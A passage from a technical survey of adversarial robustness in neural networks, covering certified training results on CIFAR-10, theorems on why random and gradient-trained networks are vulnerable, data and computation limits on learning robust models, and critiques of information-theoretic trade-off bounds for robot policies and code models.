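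*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a general version. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose calculated range is within $\delta$ of the function's true range on every box of inputs in the region. The construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each from local bumps. Clipping limits the imprecision of each slice to its thickness, and at most four slices can be imprecise for any box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to many other activation functions. So if a continuous classifier keeps its scores away from zero throughout the attacker's budget, some other network is equally robust and can be proved so with intervals. The theorem doesn't give a practical limit on that network's size or a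 way to train it.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite, that no ReLU network has interval proofs for the three points at every radius below 1. A network that did would have to output 0 at both $-1$ and 1. They show that the range calculated for some interval strictly between those points must then include 0, so one of the proofs fails.

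The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem requires one network to work for all radii up to the midpoint between the classes. Replacing the slope of 5 in $g$ with $k$, while keeping the boundaries in place, allows proofs up to a radius of $1 - 1/(4k)$. A large enough $k$ therefore covers any single radius below 1, but no finite $k$ covers them all. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains why certified accuracy is lower than standard accuracy. That seems doubtful for CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation radius is well below half the distance between the closest training images of different classes.

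Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart on a line, no such network has interval proofs of radius $\alpha$ for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is 9 points for $\alpha = 0.5$. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust for any number of these points, so requiring an interval proof here reduces what the architecture can do.

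### Tighter relaxations

Other methods track some of the dependence between numbers. They replace the set of values that part of a network can produce with a larger convex set, which has no dents or holes and is easier to calculate with. For $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the true upper limit is 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2, and the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, gives 1.5.

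*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that rewriting the network cannot fix this completely, because no finite ReLU network computes $\max(x, y)$ in a form for which a single-neuron relaxation gives exact limits on every box. With one input, the triangle relaxation can be exact for every convex function made of straight pieces, including $|x|$, for which interval arithmetic cannot be exact. The theorem about $\max$ rules out exact limits, but the 2019 result shows that approximate limits can still be as close as desired.

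Treating several neurons together gives the correct limit of 1 in this example. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that unless these methods treat the whole network at once, they also fail on some networks, and by an arbitrarily large amount. Filling in the holes adds values that a layer can never produce, and later layers can turn those values into false alarms. The paper also proves that every continuous function made of flat pieces has some network for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact limits. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing the answer. A practical alternative is branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases until it can settle each one. It is exact given enough time, but the number of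 cases can become enormous.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compared the standard and certified accuracies of several training methods under maximum-norm attacks, using published results up to 2024. The figures are percentages:

| Method | Standard, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | Certified, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | Standard, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Certified, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
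|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06 | 56.18 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| SABR | 79.89 | 63.28 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

IBP training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, calculated by interval arithmetic. The loss in adversarial training is a lower bound on the same quantity. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if one setting, $\alpha$, moves it continuously from the adversarial loss at 0 to the interval loss at 1. (The word here describes the loss and has nothing to do with the richness of the model class.) The simplest example is a weighted average:

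$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

CC-IBP averages the scores instead of the losses, and the earlier method SABR also fits the definition. At the smaller budget, CC-IBP improved on pure interval training by 12 percentage points in standard accuracy and nearly 8 in certified accuracy. Much of the accuracy lost with interval training was therefore not necessary for a guarantee. At the larger budget, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the gains were only 4.8 and 0.3 points. The best values of $\alpha$ were around 0.01 for the smaller budget and 0.5 for the larger, and standard accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. De Palma and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is customary, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

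SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz design of Zhang and colleagues, performed best on both measures at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art at that budget. It also reports further gains at $2/255$ from training a network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

Certified accuracies are higher for small $\ell_2$ attacks. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a 1-Lipschitz network, SLL, with 85.6% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 76.8% at $\varepsilon = 36/255$ and 53.3% at $108/255$. Its training included extra images from a generative model. For another design, LOT, standard accuracy rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, and certified accuracy at $36/255$ from 64.3% to 76.4%, when the network was larger and its training also included generated images. These $\ell_2$ figures are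 not comparable with the table, because a maximum-norm attack of size $8/255$ can change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, which gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, about twelve times $36/255$.

On larger images, the gap between provable accuracy and accuracy measured under attack is wide. De Palma and colleagues cite an ImageNet network that withstood the attacks tried on it for 57.7% of images at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Their own best certified accuracy, on ImageNet pictures reduced to $64 \times 64$ pixels, was 13.3% at only $1/255$. As is usual with these methods, the attack figure may overstate robustness and the certified figure may understate it.

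## Does vulnerability come from the model class or from training?

A model class that contains a robust model is of little use to a developer whose training method picks a vulnerable one. This can happen for at least four reasons. Most models in the class may be vulnerable, the training algorithm may favour vulnerable ones, the data may not be enough to identify a robust one, or finding one may take too much computation.

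### Random networks

Training usually starts from random parameters. The simplest random network is a single linear layer, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, which classifies an input by the sign of its output. If the $d$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, then $w$ has a length of about 1, so an input's distance from the decision boundary, $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$, is about $|w \cdot x|$.

Because the weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, $w \cdot x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The median distance to the boundary is therefore $0.67\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. This is 2.4% of $\|x\|$ for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and 0.17% for a $224 \times 224$ colour photograph.

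*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this scaling to random ReLU networks with several layers, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that each layer has far fewer neurons than the one before. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, the output is then at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$. Small changes to the input switch off few neurons, so the gradient's length stays above a constant near the input. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ therefore changes the sign of the output.

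*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar result for random two-layer networks with more neurons than inputs. For inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, so one gradient step of constant length is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is vastly wider than another.

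These results assume an upper limit on network width. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that random networks are vulnerable without that limit, so making the class richer by allowing extremely wide networks does not protect its typical member.

Networks for images often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved the $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ scaling for random convolutional networks with smooth activations, a fixed number of layers and limits on how the layer sizes change. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had earlier proved a theorem with no restriction on width, but it allowed larger perturbations and did not show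 how to find them.

Some of these theorems apply only to enormous networks. Bartlett and colleagues assume in their proof that the narrowest of $\ell$ hidden layers has at least $(C\ell \ln d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ neurons, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is a constant. With $\ell = 1$ and $C = 1$, a network of width 1,000 is too narrow by almost 200 orders of magnitude. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence comes from experiments.

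Very deep random networks can avoid this vulnerability, but they are useless because their output barely depends on the input's direction. Each wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width, where $d$ is the input dimension, probably gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, $d^3$ is about 480 million.

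A random network of moderate depth does no better than guessing, yet an attacker can easily change its answers. Such networks are therefore vulnerable without being capable, at least under the prediction-change definition.

Trained networks are not random, so these theorems do not explain their vulnerability. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the image vectors to length 28. At that length, the theory for random networks predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. They found an adversarial example within a few units of most images, which agrees with the prediction in order of magnitude. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear for the same reason as random ones.

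### What gradient descent prefers

Many parameter settings can fit the same training data, and a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies this bias in two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

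Earlier theorems had shown what happens once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly. With the logistic or exponential loss, the parameters keep growing, but their direction converges to a solution of the optimality conditions (known as KKT conditions) for this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example}$$

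Training therefore favours small parameters that still give every example a margin of at least 1, but it may not find the best solution.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate why this can harm robustness with $d$ perpendicular training inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, half of them with the label $+1$ and half with $-1$. Both of the following networks have one neuron per training input, and each neuron adds its output to the score with the sign of that input's label:

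| Network | Weights of neuron $j$ | Bias | Shift that changes the answer, $d = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $2x_j/d$ | $-1$ | at least 50 |
| Vulnerable | $x_j/d$ | 0 | 2.83 is enough |

Both networks give every training input a margin of exactly 1. In the robust network, the bias keeps all the other neurons switched off, and an attacker would have to move the input by at least $\sqrt{d}/2 = 50$ to switch one on. In the vulnerable network, the other neurons are exactly at their threshold. A small shift towards all 5,000 training inputs with the opposite label switches on 5,000 neurons. Each contributes 0.0004, so together they change the score by 2, from 1 to $-1$.

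The vulnerable network has smaller parameters because it doesn't need the robust network's biases. Its squared parameters add up to 10,001, compared with 20,004 for the robust network. In the vulnerable network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 reduces the sum to 200 without changing the network's outputs.

The general theorem requires the training inputs to have length $\sqrt{d}$ and to be nearly perpendicular. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, there can be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$ examples. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying the optimality conditions is then vulnerable to a single perturbation, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Subtracting it from the positive examples or adding it to the negative ones changes the network's predicted label for every example. If both labels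 are common, the perturbation's size is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ examples, while a robust network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

This result holds for any width and any starting point from which training succeeds. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one works on every network of this type that training could produce from that data.

In experiments on random inputs with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the attack also worked with far more examples than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had almost exactly the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the network's answer on all of those. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But they trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, further than ordinary training goes, to get close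 to the limit that the theorem describes.

### Accurate on new data, but still vulnerable

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs. Their data form $k$ clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. The noise around each centre is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each direction. The paper also limits the number of clusters, the noise and the amount of training data.

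With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, the networks that gradient flow is biased towards are accurate on new inputs, even if they have far more parameters than examples. This bias therefore prevents harmful overfitting. But if both labels are common, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes these networks' answers on almost every input. The same class contains an equally accurate network that withstands any perturbation smaller than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

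A linear classifier that adds up the clusters shows where the factor $\sqrt{k}$ comes from. Let its weights be $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the margin at each one is 1, but the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{k/d}$. The classifier is sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at once, although only one matters for any given input. With $d = 10{,}000$ and negligible noise, the distances to the decision boundary are:

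| Clusters | Linear classifier | One neuron per cluster, with suitable biases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 400 | 5 | 50 |

Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks are sensitive to all the clusters in a similar way, even though the networks are not linear. The law of robustness concerns how many parameters a smooth fit requires, but in this setting a network with more than enough parameters can still end up vulnerable.

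Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow the training of two-layer networks step by step. The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the initial weights are small and random, and the second layer is fixed. The paper proves that gradient descent makes each neuron's weights approximately an average of the cluster centres for one label, as Min and Vidal had conjectured earlier that year. A neuron for the positive label therefore responds to "any positive cluster" rather than to a particular one.

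More detailed labels remove this problem. Suppose the task is to distinguish animals from vehicles, and the clusters are cats, dogs, cars and lorries. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that the network learns the clusters separately if the training labels name each example's cluster. Merging its answers into "animal" and "vehicle" then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible. They also observed feature averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where more detailed labels improved robustness.

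Training on either set of labels gives a two-layer network that is almost always right on the two-label task, but the size of the perturbation it tolerates differs by a factor of order $\sqrt{k}$ between the two. This refutes an identity between capability and vulnerability, even one restricted to networks trained by gradient descent. However, the data assumptions are restrictive. Raw photographs are not nearly perpendicular, because their pixel values are never negative. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks.

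The preference for small parameters can also improve robustness. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$, a training input with a margin of 1 is $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the smallest weights that fit the data keep the closest training input as far from the boundary as possible. In the earlier example with one useful feature and 100 irrelevant ones, using all the features increases the training input's $\ell_2$ distance from 1 to 1.41. But on a typical new input, the distance falls to about 0.71, because the irrelevant features no longer agree with the label.

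### When the data do not identify the robust model

A different training algorithm cannot help if the data contain too little information. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several datasets. The networks needed significantly more examples to reach any given test accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on ordinary inputs.

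An example with Gaussian data shows how large the difference can be. Each input has $d = 10{,}000$ features and the form $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, where the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ in each feature. The entries of $\mu$ are drawn once from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the learner doesn't know them. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Someone who knew $\mu$ could build a linear classifier with almost 100% robust accuracy.

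The linear classifier with weights $y_1 x_1$ uses only one labelled example, $(x_1, y_1)$, yet its standard accuracy on new inputs is above 99.99%. Each weight is mostly noise, but the weak agreement with $\mu$ adds up over 10,000 features.

Robustness requires better knowledge of the individual features. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of the $i$-th entry of $\mu$ is some number $m_i$, typically of size $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$. For $n = 1$ that is 0.20. The attacker can shift each feature against this estimate by up to 0.5, which completely cancels what the learner knows about 99% of the features. The few remaining estimates limit the robust accuracy of every learning algorithm, averaged over the possible values of $\mu$:

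| Training examples | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

The gap grows with the dimension $d$. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, one example still suffices for standard accuracy. But the largest of the $d$ estimates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times the typical size, so the attacker can cancel all of them while $n$ is below about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\ln d)$. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/\ln d$.

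Unlabelled data can supply much of the missing information. In this example, inputs vary most along the direction of $\mu$, so a developer can estimate that direction from a large unlabelled sample and then determine its sign from a few labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Only the accuracy part depends on labels, so a developer can improve stability with unlabelled inputs. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using unlabelled inputs this way improved robustness on new inputs.

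Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some Gaussian and binary data models, more labelled training data can at first widen the gap in standard accuracy (accuracy on unattacked inputs) between robust and ordinary models. They also identify when additional data begin to shrink the gap. A correlation measured at one training set size may therefore not hold at another.

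### Robust predictors outside the class

Learning theorists call a learning rule proper if it always returns a member of the class it is learning. An improper rule can return other functions, such as a majority vote over several members. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for a proper rule to succeed. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser et al., 2019) proves that every class with finite VC dimension can also be learned robustly, but that some of these classes require an improper rule.

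A simplified version of their construction uses 300 inputs, all with the label $+1$. For every set $B$ of 100 inputs, the class contains a classifier that labels all 300 inputs correctly but mislabels one position within the attacker's reach of each input in $B$. No two classifiers share an error position. The class has VC dimension 1, because no two positions can receive all four combinations of labels.

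Now suppose that only 200 of the inputs ever occur, and the learner doesn't know which. One classifier in the class is robust on all of them, since its errors are all near the 100 inputs that never occur. A proper learner has to guess which inputs those are. After 100 training examples, at least 100 of the inputs that occur are unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the 100 that never occur. On average, at least 50 of the chosen classifier's 100 vulnerable inputs will be among the 200 that occur, so its average robust error is at least 25%. An improper learner can answer $+1$ everywhere and be perfectly robust.

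The full proof combines infinitely many such families, so no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper rule. This includes the rule that adversarial training tries to follow, which is to choose the member with the fewest robust errors on the training data. But for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed perturbations, some improper rule does learn robustly. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

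In the simplified example, every member of the class has perfect standard accuracy, and the learner has difficulty because it must choose one of them. Adding the constant function would make the class slightly more expressive and allow a proper learner to be robust.

### Robust models that take too long to find

Even with enough data and a suitable model class, finding a robust model may require too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives cases in which training a robust classifier is computationally harder than training an ordinary one.

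Nakkiran's construction with a hard function can be adapted to show such a gap. In his version, the robust classifier was slow to run. In the adapted version, the label is the output of a pseudo-random function, a cryptographic tool that combines the input's bits with a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can calculate the label quickly, but to anyone without it, the labels look random. The input still contains the number that reveals the label when there is no attack.

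An ordinary training algorithm easily finds the revealing number and produces a classifier with perfect standard accuracy but a robust error of about 50%. The class of classifiers that use some key contains one that is fast, equally accurate and perfectly robust. About 150 examples are enough to identify it, because each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong keys, leaving a chance of about one in four million that any wrong key survives. But the learner would have to search through some $10^{38}$ keys, and if the pseudo-random function is secure, no efficient algorithm does much better.

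Here, a developer who cannot break the function can achieve perfect standard accuracy but not robustness. If someone publishes the key, the developer can switch to the robust classifier without losing any accuracy, even though the task, the attacker and the model class have not changed.

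## Do information-theoretic bounds show that capability costs robustness?

Some recent bounds measure capability and robustness as amounts of information rather than numbers of mistakes. Their proofs require almost no assumptions about a model's architecture or training, so the bounds apply to a very wide range of models.

The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

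$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$$

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of either $X$ or $Y$. The data processing inequality states that if a program computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, so the computation cannot add information about $X$.

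Suppose $X$ is one of four equally likely numbers, two of them even, and $Y$ is an exact copy of it, so $I(X;Y) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. If $Z$ records only whether $Y$ is even, then $I(X;Z) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and no calculation on $Z$ can recover the lost information.

### A budget for robot policies

Tai applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. He cites an experiment in which one such model, OpenVLA-7B, completed 95% of the tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, but fewer than 5% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

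Let $X$ be the observation, $A$ the policy's action and $A^*$ the action an expert would take. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the observation, which gives $\tilde X = X + \delta$, and the policy responds with $\tilde A$. Tai defines capability as $I(A^*;A)$ and robustness as $I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)$. The subtracted term is meant to stop a policy from earning credit for copying the perturbation into its actions. For every policy with a finite set of actions, he proves that

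$$I(A^*;A) + I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta) \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde X)$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so $I(A^*;A) \le H(A^*)$.
2. The policy computes $A$ from $X$ and $\tilde A$ from $\tilde X$. Using the data processing inequality once for each calculation gives $I(A;\tilde A) \le I(A;\tilde X) \le I(X;\tilde X)$.
3. Mutual information is never negative, so $-I(A;\delta) \le 0$.

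Adding the three inequalities gives the theorem. But the first inequality limits only capability, and the other two limit only robustness, so the sum fails the coupling test.

A policy that meets Tai's conditions for equality reaches both limits at once, and he gives an example in which the policy copies its input. For instance, a robot arm might have to move to 0, 10, 20 or 30 cm, all equally common. The observation is the correct position, and the policy moves the arm there. An attacker always adds 10 cm to the observation. Capability is then $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, its maximum. The attacked action still reveals the original one, and $\delta$ never varies, so robustness is also 1.39 nats, its maximum. The total of 2.77 nats is the most the bound allows.

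In this example, the policy has the highest possible robustness score, but the arm goes to the wrong place every time the attacker acts. The score can also be zero for a policy that the attack never affects. Suppose the observation is 10 or 20, and the policy rounds it to the nearest ten. The attacker adds 1 to 10 and subtracts 1 from 20. The action never changes, so $I(A;\tilde A) = 0.69$. But the action can be inferred from $\delta$, so $I(A;\delta)$ is also 0.69 and the difference is zero.

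Tai writes that "gains in one term cost either the other term or the slack", the unused part of the budget. This is true of any two quantities whose sum has a fixed upper limit, and a robot can use up slack without losing capability or robustness. Tai's conclusion leaves out the slack and claims that any change of architecture must trade capability against robustness, which the theorem doesn't imply.

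### The size of the budget

For OpenVLA on LIBERO, Tai estimates $H(A^*)$ at about 26 nats and $I(X;\tilde X)$ at about 5,000 nats for $\varepsilon = 4/255$. He also derives a tighter bound for policies that first summarise the image with a network called an encoder, because only information the encoder keeps can affect the action. This reduces the whole budget to between 86 and 142 nats at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, depending on the set of tasks. According to Tai, a measured capability of about 7.5 nats uses 5–9% of this budget, so the bound "begins to constrain achievable performance".

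However, with these estimated encoder budgets, the bound is vacuous, because the action space is too small for any policy to reach it. An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so its entropy is at most $7 \ln 256 = 38.8$ nats. Robustness cannot exceed that, and capability cannot exceed about 27 nats, the highest estimate of $H(A^*)$. Their sum is therefore at most about 66 nats for any policy, which is less than the smallest of these budgets. A perfect policy that no attack could disturb would need only about 52 nats. The budget estimates are uncertain, because they come from a formula for independent Gaussian noise, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation to suit the image.

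Tai checked the inequality in 252 simulations with Gaussian variables and 56 attacks on OpenVLA, and found no violations. Correct measurements cannot violate a proved inequality whose assumptions hold, and the gap between the two sides is so wide here that even very inaccurate measurements would satisfy it. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, capability and robustness together averaged 7.8 nats, compared with a pixel-level budget of 3,927. Capability was 0.02 to 0.38 nats by one estimation method and 2.7 to 9.0 by another. The inequality holds with either estimate, and would also hold for a policy that moved the robot at random.

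The measured robustness does not correspond to how often attacks succeed. The table combines two of Tai's tests on one set of LIBERO tasks, and each success rate comes from only six attempts.

| $\varepsilon$ | Measured robustness (nats) | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 83% |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 67% |
| 8/255 | 1.37 | 33% |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 0% |

Tai also argues that adversarial fine-tuning raises robustness and lowers capability. But in his comparison at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it lowered measured robustness from 1.37 to 0.16 nats, while the capability he lists stayed at 7.54.

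The estimate of $I(A;\delta)$ may be part of the problem. Tai's estimate was almost zero, but he computed it using only the size of each perturbation's largest pixel change. That size is the same every time an attack uses its full budget, so the estimate would be near zero even if the perturbation's pattern revealed a lot about the action.

### The same sum for code models

Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, proves a similar bound for language models that write programs. Let $p$ be a prompt, $\tilde p$ an altered version, $c^*$ the reference solution, and $c$ and $\tilde c$ the programs that the model writes for the two prompts. If the model generates the two programs independently, then

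$$I(c^*;c) + I(c;\tilde c) \le H(c^*) + I(p;\tilde p)$$

Again, each term on the left has its own limit on the right, and equality requires both terms to reach their limits together.

Tai labels the second term "Sec", but explains that it measures how much information the two programs share, not whether an exploit succeeds or the code is insecure. In the robot paper, more information shared between normal and attacked outputs counts towards robustness, but in the code paper, a defence passes his audit only if the shared information does not increase. If shared information is a danger, the inequality sets an upper limit on capability plus danger, but proving that capability brings vulnerability would require a lower limit on vulnerability.

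Adding the two limits also hides measurement errors. Tai estimates that $I(p;\tilde p)$ is at most 12.58 nats, so $I(c;\tilde c)$ should not exceed that figure. His highest estimate of $I(c;\tilde c)$ exceeded it in six of seven configurations. In one, it was 23.5 nats, but the sum stayed within the combined budget because capability was only 5.4 nats out of a possible 18.7. The limit on $I(c;\tilde c)$ is a theorem, so the excess must come from the estimates. One run exceeded even the combined budget by 1%, which Tai attributed to the estimator.

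Another theorem in the same paper does couple its quantities. It concerns a filter $h$ that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, for instance by removing comments. If $C$ is the task, then

$$I(h(p);h(\tilde p)) \ge I(h(p);C) + I(h(\tilde p);C) - H(C)$$

If there are four equally likely tasks, two filtered prompts that both identify the task must share at least 1.39 nats of information. This lower bound rises as the filter preserves more information about the task. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Tai calculates that at least 0.84 nats must remain if the filter preserves certain features of the worked examples in the prompts.

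But this shared information may only identify the task. A filter that replaced every prompt with its task number would leave 1.39 nats shared and delete everything the attacker had added. Tai recognises this and separately tests how well a classifier can identify the type of alteration after filtering. For CodeLlama-7B, removing comments cut this signal by 51%, while the share of problems solved stayed at 36%.

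The coupled inequality holds for any three random quantities, including those in the robot paper:

$$I(A;\tilde A) \ge I(A;A^*) + I(\tilde A;A^*) - H(A^*)$$

If the amount of task information in the attacked action is fixed, raising capability raises the minimum of $I(A;\tilde A)$. Task information that survives the attack counts towards both terms, so it does not have to be divided between them.

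### An uncertainty principle for neural networks

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou et al., 2026) proposes a trade-off modelled on quantum mechanics, in which no particle has both a precise position and a precise momentum. Here "position" is the input's coordinate $x$ along some direction, and "momentum" is a derivative in that direction, related to how fast the model's loss $L(x)$ changes as the input moves.

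They weight each input by its squared loss, so that inputs the model handles badly count most, and build a wave function from the weights:

$$\psi(x) = a(x)\,e^{iL(x)}, \qquad a(x) = \frac{|L(x)|}{\sqrt{\int L(t)^2\,dt}}$$

A standard theorem of quantum mechanics, the Robertson–Schrödinger relation, then implies

$$\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the spread of the weighted inputs, and $\Delta p$ is the spread of the momentum operator $-i\,d/dx$. The full relation also includes a term for the correlation between position and gradient. Zhang and colleagues argue that training squeezes the difficult inputs into a thin layer near the decision boundary, which improves accuracy but must increase sensitivity.

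The relation holds for every suitable wave function, including those that don't come from a neural network. Neither spread measures capability. Because the weights always add up to 1, $\Delta x$ describes where the high-loss inputs lie but not how many mistakes the model makes. Zhang and colleagues link accuracy to a related quantity, the smallest spread of any mixture of position and momentum. They say that it "often co-varies inversely with clean accuracy", which they expect but do not prove.

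The other spread measures sensitivity only in part. Working it out from the definitions gives

$$(\Delta p)^2 = \mathrm{Var}\left[L'(x)\right] + \int a'(x)^2\,dx$$

where the variance uses the loss weights. The first term is the spread of the real loss gradient. The second depends only on the shape of the weights, so it stays the same if the loss shrinks by the same factor everywhere, and it is large enough to satisfy $\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge 1/2$ by itself.

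For example, suppose all inputs with a certain label lie on a line and have the loss $L(x) = s\,e^{-x^2/4}$. Then $\Delta x = 1$ and the second term is $1/4$, whatever $s$ is. The spread of the real gradient is about 0.30 for $s = 1$ but 0.003 for $s = 0.01$. If $L$ is the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), the model with $s = 0.01$ gives the right answer a probability of at least 99% everywhere on the line. It therefore makes no mistakes, and an attacker cannot cause one by moving an input any distance along the line. The uncertainty relation thus allows perfect accuracy and perfect robustness together.

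The experiments measure neither spread. They use a substitute, the cosine of the angle between an input and its loss gradient, which was higher on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained networks with noise in place of the pixels that contributed most to this cosine. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the accuracies were:

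| Training | Standard | Under PGD | Lowest under three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Masking | 85.3% | 77.6% | 1.3% |
| Masking and regularisation | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% |
| TRADES | 74.6% | 44.1% | 42.3% |

The last column gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Masking made errors hard for PGD to find, but an attack that maximised a different loss function found them for almost every image. In this comparison, adding regularisation, which mainly kept the network's scores from spreading too far apart, raised both standard accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack.

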